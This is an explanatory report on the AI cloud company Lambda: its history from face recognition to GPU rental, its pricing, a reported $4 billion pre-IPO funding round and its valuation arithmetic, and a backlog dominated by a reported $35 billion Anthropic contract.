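# Lambda's reported $4 billion funding round and its planned 2027 stock market listing

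## What is Lambda, and what does it sell?

Lambda is an American company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. It buys chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, installs them in data centers and charges AI developers to use them, either by the hour or under multi-year contracts. The brothers Stephen and Michael Balaban started the company, long known as Lambda Labs, in the early 2010s, and it is based in San Jose, California. It began with face recognition software and a photo app, then sold computers for about eight years, and only in 2025 gave up everything except renting. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Lambda was raising up to $4 billion from investors, ahead of a stock market listing planned for 2027.

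### Chips, clusters and clouds

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw the images in video games, which requires many small calculations at once. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, need the same sort of arithmetic. Developers use GPUs to train a network by running large amounts of data through it to adjust its internal numbers. They also use GPUs to run the finished network for its users, which the industry calls inference. A single GPU can handle a small model, but the largest models need thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months.

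A GPU cluster is a group of servers, often with eight GPUs in each, connected by a very fast network that lets the chips exchange partial results. Lambda used to sell such clusters outright. In December 2020, The Next Platform, a trade publication on high-end computing, described one in which each rack held 40 GPUs, drew up to 37 kilowatts and cost around $650,000. The largest version joined twenty racks. In Sacra's *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices*, a customer at the drug discovery company explained that each of its training runs on Lambda is one large calculation spread over many GPUs working in step, so the GPUs typically have to be identical and the links between them fast. Iambic paid Lambda $500,000 to $1 million a month for this work. It did most of its inference, where demand can come in bursts, on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

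Whether to rent or buy depends mostly on how steadily a customer will use the chips. Lekhi (2025), in *Lambda*, a profile for Contrary Research, put the price of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips at $25,000 to $40,000 each. According to Lambda's *AI cloud pricing*, an H100 in an eight-GPU server rented for $3.99 an hour in October 2026. At that rate, a customer renting one continuously would pay the chip's purchase price in roughly nine to fourteen months. But buying costs more than the price of the chip, because the owner also needs a server, a network, a building with enough power and cooling, and people to repair things. The owner also pays for the chip while it sits idle, and still has it when a better one comes out. Even so, Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, acknowledges that organizations with stable, long-term needs may spend less by owning.

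Most companies that rent computing power get it from a general cloud provider, which also offers services such as databases, storage and web hosting. The largest of these providers are called hyperscalers. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud held about 64% of the world cloud market in 2025, according to Lekhi. Lambda and its listed rival CoreWeave are neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (Activant Capital, 2026) argues that neoclouds keep their overheads down by offering only a few server types, whereas the big three sell every size of machine in every region.

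In 2020, Michael Balaban also gave The Next Platform an engineering argument for specializing. Amazon had built its cloud mainly for online commerce, where an hour's outage can do enormous economic damage, so its data centers carry a lot of duplicate equipment. A three-day training run can lose an hour without much harm, so a specialist can leave out some of that equipment and pack its machines more tightly. He estimated that a typical cloud rack then had 11 to 14 kilowatts of power and cooling, and he thought 50 was possible. Most neocloud racks now use liquid cooling and support more than 100 kilowatts each, according to Activant Capital.

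Hyperscalers compete with Lambda for customers, but they also rent capacity from it when their own runs short. Microsoft is among Lambda's largest customers.

### From face recognition to servers

Sources disagree on when Lambda began. Stephen Balaban, the elder brother, who was chief executive until 2026 and is now chief technology officer, told Investment Reports in an interview (*Stephen Balaban*, 2026) that he started it in 2012 as a face and image recognition company. The Next Platform, which interviewed both brothers, gave 2013. It reported that Stephen joined Perceptio, a startup working on face recognition for iPhones, in late 2012 and founded Lambda a few months after Apple bought Perceptio in August 2013. Both dates could be right if Lambda began as a side project and later became a full-time company, but that is a guess.

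Lambda's first product was a face recognition service that other developers could build into their apps. Facebook had bought a popular one, Face.com, in June 2012 and shut it down, which by Lekhi's account left more than 45,000 developers without the service. Lambda offered a replacement that was free at first. In 2013 it released a version for Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, with features such as finding friends in a crowd. The launch was controversial, according to VentureBeat's *Lambda Labs raises $15M for AI-optimized hardware infrastructure* (July 2021). At one point the service handled over 5 million requests a month. It evidently did not bring in enough money, since Stephen Balaban told Investment Reports that the company added a consulting business "to stay alive".

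In 2015 the brothers read a research paper on redrawing a photograph in the style of a famous painting and turned the idea into an app called DreamScope. They ran it on one GPU server rented from AWS and posted about it on Reddit. At one point 30,000 people a day were signing up. The AWS bill rose to $40,000 a month, and the company expected to run out of money within two or three months.

Michael Balaban told The Next Platform that Lambda had looked at the machines it was renting from Amazon, concluded that they were "just normal hardware", and worked out that it could build the capacity itself for a one-time $60,000. He reckoned that the machines would pay for themselves in a month and a half, and his other figures roughly agree. The AWS bill afterwards fell by 95%, saving about $38,000 a month, enough to recover $60,000 in just under seven weeks. But this calculation leaves out electricity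 and floor space, which were the difficult part. Commercial data center space was expensive, and the machines ended up in the mansion of a friend who had plenty of power. Balaban warned that the times and the hardware had changed since, so the episode helps explain why Lambda went into hardware but is a weaker guide to what owning a cluster costs today.

In late 2016 the brothers realized that many other people working on AI had the same problem with their AWS bills. They began selling GPU servers, on Amazon's online store among other places, and found this a better business than the app. In 2017 they added workstations with four GPUs and a rack server. Universities were the main early buyers. By 2020 Stephen Balaban counted 47 of the 50 richest American research universities as customers. Lambda (2025) later claimed 97% of all US universities. In *No side quests for Lambda*, an article for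 Sacra, Asplund (2026) gives the figure as 97% of *top research* universities, which is more consistent with the earlier count.

Stephen Balaban told The Next Platform in 2020 that Lambda had been profitable since a funding round in 2017. Seven months later he told VentureBeat that it had been profitable under standard accounting rules since 2019, a narrower and probably safer claim. In 2021, when Lambda had a little over 40 employees, he said sales were running at $60 million a year. Lambda did not publish its results, so his two profit claims and the sales figure rest on his word.

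### The move to renting

Lambda formally launched its GPU cloud in 2018 to complement its hardware. Customers could develop a model on a Lambda machine in the office and rent more computing power when they needed it. Robert Brooks IV, the chief commercial officer, recalled on the podcast of The Deep View, a technology newsletter, that in 2018 and 2019 he still had to persuade customers to use GPUs at all. The boom in large language models changed that. In February 2024 Lambda raised $320 million to build clusters of thousands of GPUs, The Next Platform reported, and by March 2025 Lambda had more than 150,000 cloud users.

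It then closed its other lines in quick succession. Lambda's *On-Premises to Cloud Consultation*, a notice to hardware customers, gives August 29, 2025 as the end of the workstation and server business. On September 25, Lambda shut down its Inference API, which let developers send questions to a range of open AI models on Lambda's machines without setting up a server, and Lambda Chat, a chatbot for the same kind of models. The September shutdown looks abrupt because Lambda had promised to keep developing Lambda Chat when it announced a $480 million funding round in February 2025.

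Lambda said it ended hardware sales because each new generation of chips is harder for customers to power, cool and maintain on their own premises. That is plausible, though a company hoping to move customers to its cloud would say the same. Asplund says GPUs had become too scarce and valuable to sell once when Lambda could rent them out repeatedly. Asplund puts the hardware business Lambda gave up at about $100 million as of 2024, while TBPN Digest's *Lambda Labs CEO Stephen Balaban on raising $1.5B equity round* (2025), a summary of an interview, puts it at $200 million.

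Lambda ended its Inference API even though, according to TBPN Digest, Stephen Balaban expected inference to grow from half of all demand for AI computing to three quarters within five years. Lambda no longer runs models itself as a service open to anyone, but customers can still run inference on GPUs they rent from it. Lambda charges for the hours whether or not anyone uses the model. Asplund interprets the closure as a way to free chips for multi-year contracts, which keep the chips busy and fix the income in advance.

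### What customers can rent today

Lambda's simplest product is an instance, a server or part of one that a customer rents by the hour. Anyone with a credit card can sign up. Clusters come with a minimum commitment, and customers who want one for more than a year have to negotiate. The table gives October 2026 list prices for the H100 and the newer B200.

| Product | Size | Commitment | H100, per GPU-hour | B200, per GPU-hour |
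|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 1 to 8 GPUs | None | $3.99 to $4.29 | $6.69 to $6.99 |
| 1-Click Cluster | 16 GPUs and up | 2 weeks to 1 year | $5.54 to $6.16 | $8.87 to $9.86 |
| Longer reservation | 16 GPUs and up | Over 1 year | Negotiated | Negotiated |

At these prices, the smallest H100 cluster costs about $33,000 for two weeks, and 256 B200s cost nearly $20 million for a year. A customer who commits to a cluster pays more per chip than one who rents by the hour, probably because a cluster comes with the fast network and guarantees all the chips at once, while instances are first come, first served. In January 2026 Lambda charged $2.99 an hour for an H100 in an eight-GPU server and $4.99 for a B200, and both prices rose by about a third over the next nine months.

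Lambda's largest customers buy outside its price list. Brooks told The Deep View that AI laboratories and hyperscalers need far more than a public cloud can offer, and that Lambda's engineers work with the customer's engineers to design machines with tens of thousands of GPUs. Some of these customers use bare metal, meaning they control the servers directly, without the software that normally divides a machine among several users. A whole building may serve one customer. According to Sacra, a single customer has reserved the entire first phase of Lambda's Kansas City site, planned for more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and 24 megawatts, under a multi-year agreement. A 23-megawatt site in Chicago also has one tenant.

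This differs from Lambda's early cloud business, in which a researcher could rent one GPU for an afternoon and leave at any time, but there were many such customers. The tenant of a 24-megawatt building is committed for years, and if it delays, renegotiates or does not renew, Lambda has no large group of small customers ready to take the space. Sacra lists this dependence on a few large customers among the company's main risks.

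### Shares, loans and orders

Lambda has to pay for its chips long before customers have paid for using them, so it needs outside money, which it can raise as equity or debt. With equity, investors buy shares in the company. The company never has to pay them back, and they gain or lose with its value. With debt, the company borrows money and must repay it with interest regardless of how the business performs. Lambda's July 2021 fundraising included $15 million in equity and a $9.5 million loan facility.

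When investors buy new shares, they and the company first agree on what the existing shares are worth, which is called the pre-money valuation. The post-money valuation adds the new cash. In November 2025 Lambda raised a little over $1.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $5.9 billion, according to Sacra. That implies a pre-money valuation of about $4.4 billion and gives the new investors roughly a quarter of the company. The two valuations can differ by billions of dollars in a large round, so it matters which one a news report gives.

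Backlog is the value of signed contracts that a company has not yet delivered and counted as revenue. If a customer agrees to pay $400 million for four years of computing in equal parts, then after one year $100 million has become revenue and $300 million is still backlog. The company will receive that $300 million only if it gets the chips running and the customer keeps paying. Lambda's reported backlog of about $50 billion is many times its yearly sales.

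An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. Stephen Balaban told Investment Reports in July 2026 that going public is attractive because public markets are larger. He said a company that keeps needing more capital wants to sell to as many buyers as possible, and he put private equity markets in the United States at about $13 trillion, compared with more than $100 trillion for public markets.

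## What was reported about the $4 billion round, and what is unknown?

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 6, 2026, that Lambda was raising up to $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of $14.5 billion, in what would be its last round before an IPO. The newspaper said Blackstone and Coatue Management were leading the round. Blackstone invests money for pension funds and other clients in property, loans and private companies, and Coatue is an investment firm with a large technology business. Lead investors usually negotiate the price and put in much of the money, and others then join on similar terms. Nobody has reported who else might take part.

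### Who is behind each claim

*AI算力订单暴增至500亿美元！英伟达支持的Lambda拟融资40亿美元冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of the report from 东方财富网, attributes the amount, the lead investors and the price to unnamed people familiar with the matter. These people could work for Lambda, an investor or a bank, and some may benefit if the press reports a high number.

The Journal also had a letter to limited partners that gave 2027 as management's target for the IPO, according to a Hong Kong account, now財經's *輝達投資雲端初創Lambda擬籌40億美元 估值145億美元*. Limited partners are the institutions and wealthy families that put money into an investment fund without running it. Lambda is a corporation and has shareholders, so the letter probably came from a fund that owns Lambda shares or hopes to buy some, although the Hong Kong account calls the recipients Lambda's own limited partners. The letter is somewhat better evidence than an anonymous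 remark, because a fund manager who misleads the fund's investors can get into legal trouble, but it is still secondhand evidence of what Lambda's management intends.

东方财富网 reports that the $14.5 billion valuation is pre-money, while now財經 does not specify. If it were post-money, the existing shares would be worth only $10.5 billion and the new investors would get 27.6% of the company. 东方财富网 is probably right, since a reporter is unlikely to add "pre-money" by accident.

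Lambda has confirmed much less than was reported. On October 22, more than two weeks after the Journal's report, its list of announcements included no new equity round. It announced its previous one, the Series E, in November 2025, and has also announced several loans, including two large debt financings in 2026. Lambda expects more than $1.5 billion in revenue for 2026, according to 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药* (2026), a Chinese report from August.

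As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the round had closed or changed in size, and Lambda had made no public statement about it. This may not mean much, because the Series E also took months. Bloomberg had reported the Series E talks by mid-August 2025, and Lambda announced the result about three months later, on November 18. On the same schedule, the round reported in October would close in early January 2027.

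### The talks in August

Six weeks before the Journal's report, Bloomberg reported that Lambda was discussing a smaller round of up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more (Dina, 2026, *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*, The Next Web). The terms were not final, and no investors had been named. Lambda had already received several term sheets, according to 金融界. A term sheet is a short document in which an investor proposes a price and the main conditions, and most of it is not binding. Lambda did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

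The August and October reports probably describe the same round at different stages, though this is unconfirmed. Both concern money to prepare for a 2027 listing, and a company with several term sheets in August could well have chosen its lead investors by October.

How much the price rose in those six weeks depends on whether the $12 billion was a pre-money or post-money figure. If it was pre-money, the value of the existing shares rose 21%. If it was post-money and included $3 billion of new cash, the existing shares were worth $9 billion in August and their value rose 61%. Both percentages are approximate because Bloomberg's report said "or more". One likely reason for the increase is that Lambda's backlog reportedly grew from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September, mostly because of a commitment from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The August investors may already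 have known about some of that growth.

Early reports were a poor guide to the final terms of Lambda's November 2025 round. In August 2025, Lambda was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of $4 billion to $5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lambda Eyes Funding at Over $4 Billion Valuation* (2025). In November, Lambda announced a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft and raised more than $1.5 billion at a valuation of about $5.9 billion. The reported amount was too low that time, but "up to $4 billion" is a ceiling, so the final amount of the new round could just as well be smaller.

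### How much of the company the new investors would own

The new investors' share is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation. If they put in $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of $14.5 billion, the post-money valuation is $18.5 billion and they own about 21.6%. The table also shows their share for a $3 billion round at the same pre-money valuation, and for the August terms, assuming $12 billion was the pre-money valuation.

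| | October price, $4 billion raised | October price, $3 billion raised | August terms, $3 billion raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $14.5 billion | $14.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $18.5 billion | $17.5 billion | $15 billion |
| New investors' share | 21.6% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| What a 10% owner holds afterwards | 7.8% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The last row shows dilution, the shrinking of existing owners' percentage stakes when a company issues new shares. Dilution does not by itself make an owner poorer. A 10% stake in a company worth $14.5 billion is worth $1.45 billion, and a 7.8% stake in a company worth $18.5 billion is worth about the same. The owner loses only if Lambda sells the new shares for less than they are worth or spends the money badly.

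The table also shows that Lambda would receive a third more money on the October terms than on the August terms but, because the price is higher, would give up only 1.6 percentage points more of the company.

These calculations assume that Lambda issues new shares for the whole $4 billion. In late rounds, founders, employees or early investors often sell some of their existing shares to the new investors, and the company doesn't receive that money. If $1 billion of the $4 billion went to existing shareholders, Lambda would receive $3 billion, the post-money valuation would be $17.5 billion, and the new investors would own 22.9%. Nobody has reported whether this round includes such sales.

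### Terms that could change the price

Nobody has reported what kind of shares or other securities Lambda is selling, whether the new investors will get board seats or a veto over major decisions, or what protection they have if Lambda's value falls. Lambda has not said how it would spend the money, but it earmarked its Series E for data centers, so the new money would probably go to chips and buildings. Dina suggests that Lambda may also be raising money because investors can price a newly listed company more easily if borrowing does not dominate its finances.

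How to interpret the $14.5 billion valuation depends on the kind of share sold. Founders and employees of a private company usually hold ordinary shares (called common stock in the US), while outside investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights. The headline valuation multiplies the price of one new share by the total number of shares, as if all shares were worth the same. Suppose a new preferred share sells for $79 and its extra rights are worth $10. An ordinary share is then worth $69, and the headline valuation is $10 too high for every share without those rights.

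The most common of these rights is a liquidation preference, which lets investors get their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company is sold or closes down. Suppose Lambda raises the full $4 billion on these terms, and a later sale leaves $10 billion for shareholders after lenders are repaid. The new investors' 21.6% stake would be worth about $2.2 billion, so they would take their $4 billion back instead. Everyone else would divide the remaining $6 billion, rather than the $7.8 billion their 78.4% stake would otherwise bring.

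Preferred shares normally convert to ordinary shares at an IPO, which ends the liquidation preference, so this right would hardly matter if Lambda lists as planned. But some late investors also negotiate a ratchet, which gives them extra shares if the IPO price is lower than the price they paid. Suppose Lambda raises $4 billion and then lists at a value of $12 billion, not counting new money from the IPO. Without a ratchet, the new investors' stake would be worth about $2.6 billion. A full ratchet would raise their stake to $4 billion, a third of the company, and leave everyone else with $8 billion instead of $9.4 billion. Such a clause makes the headline price much less informative, because the investors have little to lose from overpaying.

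These rights are examples. They are common, but nothing else public suggests that the October investors asked for either. Earlier in 2026 Lambda was reportedly ready to offer investors a discount on its IPO price and compensation for delay, which makes such terms more plausible. By August, however, it had several offers, and a company in that position can usually refuse the more demanding ones.

### The earlier rounds

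The table lists Lambda's last three equity rounds and a sale of convertible notes that the press reported in January 2026. The valuations come from *Lambda Upcoming IPO* (2026), a page by Forge, which runs a market in private companies' shares. The share prices come from AccessIPOs' *Lambda IPO*, which credits the data firm Caplight.

| Round | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation | Price per share | Outcome |
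|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series C, February 2024 | $320 million | US Innovative Technology Fund | $1.5 billion | $15.31 | Closed |
| Series D, February 2025 | $480 million | Andra Capital and SGW | $2.5 billion | $18.01 | Closed |
| Series E, November 2025 | Over $1.5 billion | TWG Global | $5.9 billion | $32.27 | Closed |
| Convertible notes, reported January 2026 | $350 million | Mubadala Capital | None reported | About 20% below the IPO price | Probably closed, not confirmed by Lambda |

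Billionaire investor Thomas Tull runs the US Innovative Technology Fund, which led the Series C. He also leads TWG Global with Mark Walter, and his fund joined the Series E, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Lambda raises $1.5B+ to build data centers* (2025). SGW is the family office of Scott Hassan, an early investor in Google. Blackstone and Coatue did not lead any of these rounds.

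Between the Series C and the Series E, Lambda's valuation almost quadrupled, but its share price only about doubled. The difference comes from new shares. Each round adds the cash raised to the valuation and increases the number of shares, and Lambda also issues shares at other times, for instance to employees. The growth in valuation therefore greatly overstates the gain for someone who invested in 2024, which is measured by the share price.

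According to Sacra, Lambda has raised about $2.36 billion in equity. The October round could raise considerably more than that, and so could a $3 billion round.

The January financing was a different kind of deal, which Forge describes as convertible notes, or loans that later turn into shares. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Lambda was trying to raise at least $350 million and that Mubadala Capital, which manages money for the government of the United Arab Emirates and others, was in talks to lead. At a 20% discount to the IPO price, $350 million would buy shares worth $437.5 million, an immediate gain of $87.5 million for the noteholders at the other shareholders' expense. Lambda would also have to pay penalties if it did not go public within a year.

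The sources disagree on whether this deal went through. StartupIntros (2026), a database of funding rounds, dates the announcement to February 3, 2026, and Komo's *How much has Lambda raised?*, a page that gathers information from other sites, says the notes closed in early 2026. But in June, Forge still described Lambda as raising the money. Sacra's $2.36 billion figure is almost exactly the sum of the rounds up to the Series E, so it seems to exclude the notes, though Sacra may count them as debt. The notes probably did close. If so, they are likely to add shares at the IPO, and it is unclear whether the $14.5 billion already allows for them.

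In August 2025, Bloomberg's sources also described a Lambda round as the last before its IPO, which they expected as early as that year (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In January 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that a $350 million round might be the last (*AI cloud provider Lambda reportedly raising $350M round*, 2026). The October description is best read as a statement of Lambda's plans, which have already changed twice. Companies tend to sell convertible notes when they are serious about going public, as The Information pointed out in a column that used Lambda as an example, but the notes do not fix a date.

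### How much the price has risen

Measuring the increase since the Series E requires a firm figure for that round. Forge and Sacra both give $5.9 billion, and AccessIPOs gives $6.0 billion. Their agreement is limited evidence because the figures may not be independent. 东方财富网 traces the $5.9 billion to Lambda's announcements and Forge's own estimate, and other sites may have copied it from those sources.

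The best estimate of Lambda's Series E valuation is $5.9 billion post-money, which share prices partly support. In June 2026 Forge estimated Lambda's share price at $49.25 and the whole company at $9 billion, which implies about 183 million shares. At Caplight's Series E price of $32.27, that many shares come to $5.9 billion. None of these sources supports a lower figure of $5.43 billion, which would require about 168 million shares at the same price.

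The fair comparison is between Lambda's $5.9 billion post-money valuation in the earlier round and the $14.5 billion pre-money valuation in the new one, since neither includes the new round's cash. The second is almost two and a half times the first, a rise of 146% in less than eleven months. The $18.5 billion post-money figure is more than three times the earlier valuation, but it includes the $4 billion that the new investors would have just paid in. With 183 million shares, the October price works out at about $79 a share. The true figure is probably a little lower, because Lambda is likely to have issued or promised more shares since the Series E.

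Forge's $9 billion valuation suggests that part of the rise happened by June, before the reported jump in orders. But Forge calculates its price with a model that combines funding rounds, trades in existing shares and offers to trade, and it warns that the model may rely on very few of these. Komo, citing Forge's trading data, gives a value of $11 billion to $12 billion in early 2026. Either the price fell by 18% to 25% before June and then recovered, or one of these numbers is unreliable.

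### Why Blackstone and Coatue might invest

Neither Blackstone nor Coatue appears to have publicly explained why it would invest in Lambda, but an investment would be consistent with their earlier work together on a similar business. In February 2026, Blackstone's funds led a $10 billion loan to Firmus, an Australian company that builds AI data centers, with Coatue's support. Firmus planned to spend the money on computing equipment, first for a site in Melbourne, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised it.

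Blackstone has been buying into other parts of the industry too. In May it announced a joint venture with Google, which Campbell described in *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*. Blackstone promised $5 billion for 500 megawatts' worth of Google's own AI chips, which a new company will use to sell computing power. In November one of Blackstone's property funds agreed to buy buildings on two Amazon data center campuses for $5 billion. The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026) reported that the firm aims to become one of the largest backers of AI infrastructure.

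That new company could compete with Lambda for customers, using chips that compete with Nvidia's. A stake in Lambda would give Blackstone a share in the profits whichever chips customers prefer, but it would also make Blackstone a leading investor in two rivals. If the stake came with a seat on Lambda's board, the other shareholders would have reason to ask what information Blackstone could see.

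Buying shares in Lambda would also be riskier than lending to Firmus. The Firmus loan is senior and secured, so the lenders are among the first to be repaid and can claim particular assets if the company defaults. Lambda's shareholders, even those with preferred shares, would be paid only after all its lenders. Blackstone and Coatue would be taking that risk at almost two and a half times the price investors paid in November 2025.

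## What is in Lambda's $50 billion of orders?

Lambda's backlog rose from $15 billion in June 2026 to $50 billion in September, according to now財經, which cited an October report in the Wall Street Journal. A contract with Anthropic is large enough to account for the whole increase. On August 31, the Journal reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay Lambda $35 billion, equal to 70% of the September total, for computing power at a site in Texas.

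The two numbers are so close that Lambda's other business is hardly visible in them. Lambda delivered some of its older orders over the summer, perhaps $400 million worth if 2026 revenue comes to $1.5 billion. It must therefore have signed roughly as much new business with other customers, unless rounding hides a small decline.

The definition of the $50 billion is also unclear. American accounting rules require a listed company to report what its customers still owe under firm contracts. Lambda is private, and its backlog figures probably come from the same investor letter as its IPO date. Those figures could follow a looser definition, such as one that includes years a customer may choose to add or cancel. Lambda would have to clarify this in its IPO prospectus.

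### The Anthropic contract

Everything public about Lambda's contract with Anthropic comes from unnamed people. A source told Reuters that it was worth $35 billion and covered about 350 megawatts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic signs US35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia backed Lambda source says*. A source also told AFP that it would last six years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*. Neither company immediately answered Reuters, and two days later w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026) noted that no party had commented publicly. The accounts agree, but several may come from the same person.

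Spread evenly over six years, $35 billion is about $5.8 billion a year, nearly four times the revenue Lambda expects from all its customers in 2026. The payments will probably start lower and rise as the site fills with chips.

The site is in Nueces County, on the Texas coast, where Hut 8, a bitcoin mining company that now develops data centers, is building a campus called Beacon Point. Hut 8 (2026) announced a 15-year lease there in May for 352 megawatts of IT capacity, which is power for the computers alone, excluding cooling and other overheads. In July it announced a second lease of the same size to the same tenant. Hut 8 describes the tenant only as a company with a high investment-grade rating, but the press has identified it as Nvidia. Nvidia would then give Lambda access to the building for an undisclosed payment.

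Anthropic's 350 megawatts match one of the two leases, but which one is not public, and the start date depends on it. Batycka reports in *Hut 8 launches Beacon Point AI lease worth $9.8b* that the first phase should get power in the first quarter of 2027 and its first data hall in the third. Hut 8 said in July that the first hall of the second phase is due in the second quarter of 2028. So Lambda will probably earn nothing at Beacon Point before the second half of 2027, and it could go public before Anthropic uses any chips there. Lambda could start earning sooner if Anthropic pays in advance or takes temporary capacity elsewhere.

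Nvidia will make the chips. No report names the model, but the dates suggest Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, or something later. Their ownership is less clear. Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* describes Lambda as installing "Nvidia-purchased chips", which could mean chips bought from Nvidia or chips bought by Nvidia. If Nvidia owns them, Lambda will need to borrow much less but will have to pay Nvidia a large part of the $35 billion.

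The conditions are also unknown, including any deposit, the minimum Anthropic must pay if it uses less than planned, its right to cancel, and the penalty if Lambda delivers late. The lease on the building runs for 15 years and Anthropic's agreement for six, so someone will have to find a customer for the other nine years or pay rent on an empty building.

### How many megawatts $35 billion buys

The industry measures data centers in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a building can hold. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 after inking $35B cloud deal with Lambda*, estimated that Anthropic was getting 350 to 437 megawatts. She divided the deal's $35 billion by the $80 billion to $100 billion that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of AI infrastructure would soon cost to build.

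But Anthropic is renting the equipment, and rent differs from construction cost in two ways. It also has to cover electricity, staff, interest and profit, so $35 billion of rent pays for less than $35 billion of construction. On the other hand, a customer who rents for only part of the equipment's life needs to pay for only part of its cost, so the same money can secure more megawatts for a shorter time. Correcting for both gives this formula:

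megawatts = (contract value × share of rent that goes to construction) ÷ (construction cost per megawatt × share of the equipment's life that the contract covers)

The table applies it to a $35 billion contract, assuming that a gigawatt costs $90 billion to build (the middle of Huang's range) and that the equipment lasts six years. The margin is the rent left after construction costs, and electricity and interest still have to be paid out of it.

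| Margin after construction | 3-year contract | 4-year contract | 6-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 778 MW | 583 MW | 389 MW |
| 25% | 583 MW | 438 MW | 292 MW |
| 50% | 389 MW | 292 MW | 194 MW |

Deutscher's method corresponds to the top right cell, where Lambda spends all of the rent on construction, leaving nothing for electricity. With the reported six-year contract, any realistic margin gives a lower number than hers. A three-year contract with a 50% margin would also give 389 megawatts, but only because the two corrections cancel out.

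Even so, the Reuters source gave about 350 megawatts, the bottom of her range. Another rental contract supports that figure better than construction costs do. Anthropic is paying Nscale, a London-based neocloud, $44.6 billion for about 460 megawatts in West Virginia, also over six years, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). At that rate, $97 million per megawatt, $35 billion would buy 361 megawatts. Deutscher's estimate came close because six years' rent on a megawatt happens to be about the same as Huang's figure for building one.

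If both numbers are right, it is hard to see how Lambda would make a profit. Building 350 megawatts at Huang's prices would cost $28 billion to $35 billion, leaving at most $7 billion over six years for everything else. Lambda's costs may well be lower, because Huang was talking about future systems and his figure may include the building, which Hut 8 is paying for. Hut 8's second lease is worth $9.8 billion over 15 years, with the rent rising 3% a year. The first six years of rent on those terms would come to about $3.4 billion, though Lambda may pay Nvidia more or less than that.

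The estimate also depends on whether Huang's gigawatt refers to grid power or IT capacity. Beacon Point draws 1,000 megawatts from the grid to supply 704 megawatts of IT capacity, so 352 megawatts of IT capacity requires about 500 megawatts from the grid. If Huang meant grid power, the equipment for Anthropic would cost $40 billion to $50 billion, more than the entire contract. His range is too imprecise to show how much Anthropic is buying or what Lambda will earn.

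The price per chip is another check. At the density planned for Kansas City (10,000 GPUs in 24 megawatts), 350 megawatts would hold about 146,000 GPUs, and Anthropic would pay roughly $4.60 an hour for each. Lambda's list price for a B200 was at least $6.69 in October, but a customer taking a whole site for six years would expect a large discount. Newer chips use more power, so the actual number of GPUs is probably lower and the hourly price for each higher.

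### The other $15 billion

Lambda's multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft is better documented than the one with Anthropic, because Lambda announced it itself, in November 2025. Under the multiyear agreement, Lambda supplies infrastructure with tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, according to 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026). The agreement's value could fall anywhere in a wide range. For example, 30,000 GPUs rented for five years at $3 an hour would bring in $3.9 billion, and 80,000 would bring in $10.5 billion. Microsoft is one of the most creditworthy companies in the world, so it is unlikely to default. The greater risk is that Microsoft, which builds its own data centers, will not renew.

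Lambda also has a contract with Hudson River Trading, a New York firm that trades securities by computer. The firm's demand for computing depends more on trading profits than on sales of AI products, which makes it a useful customer if AI developers cut back. Nvidia itself rents chips from Lambda, under agreements worth $1.5 billion when it signed them.

These smaller contracts do little to reduce Lambda's dependence on Anthropic. If the other customers together kept paying $1.5 billion a year, Anthropic's $5.8 billion would be about 80% of revenue once the Texas site was full. If Lambda instead delivered the other $15 billion of orders evenly over five years, Anthropic's share would be 66%. But Sacra notes that long contracts with leading AI developers make future revenue easier to predict and chips easier to finance.

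### How an order becomes revenue

Before any chips can run, the grid company has to connect the site, and the developer has to finish a hall with working cooling. Lambda then installs, links and tests the servers, usually with the customer. Lambda can start charging for a group of servers only when the customer accepts it, and that part of the backlog then begins to turn into revenue, month by month. BTW Media makes the same point about Hut 8, whose $19.6 billion of leases at Beacon Point also depend on construction, finance and a single tenant.

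Lambda therefore relies on Hut 8's schedule as well as its own. The signs from Hut 8 are fairly good. An agreement with AEP Texas, the local grid company, covers all 1,000 megawatts for the campus. In July Hut 8 said it was preparing the site, had bought the equipment that takes longest to arrive, and still expected first power in the first quarter of 2027. In November it reported that its contracted projects were moving toward delivery. These are Hut 8's own statements, and most of the construction was still to be done when it made them.

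At full capacity, six months of the Anthropic contract is worth $2.9 billion. If a building is six months late, Lambda would receive that money later if the six-year term begins when the servers start working, or lose it if the contract has a fixed end date. In either case, Lambda may already be paying interest on idle chips, which lose value as newer ones are released. Many large supply contracts also let the customer leave if a delay lasts beyond an agreed date, and Anthropic may have negotiated such a right.

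Lambda expected close to $600 million of revenue in 2024 but later told investors to expect about $400 million, according to Sacra, which cites this as a reason for caution about the 2026 forecast. That forecast also depends on when chips start working.

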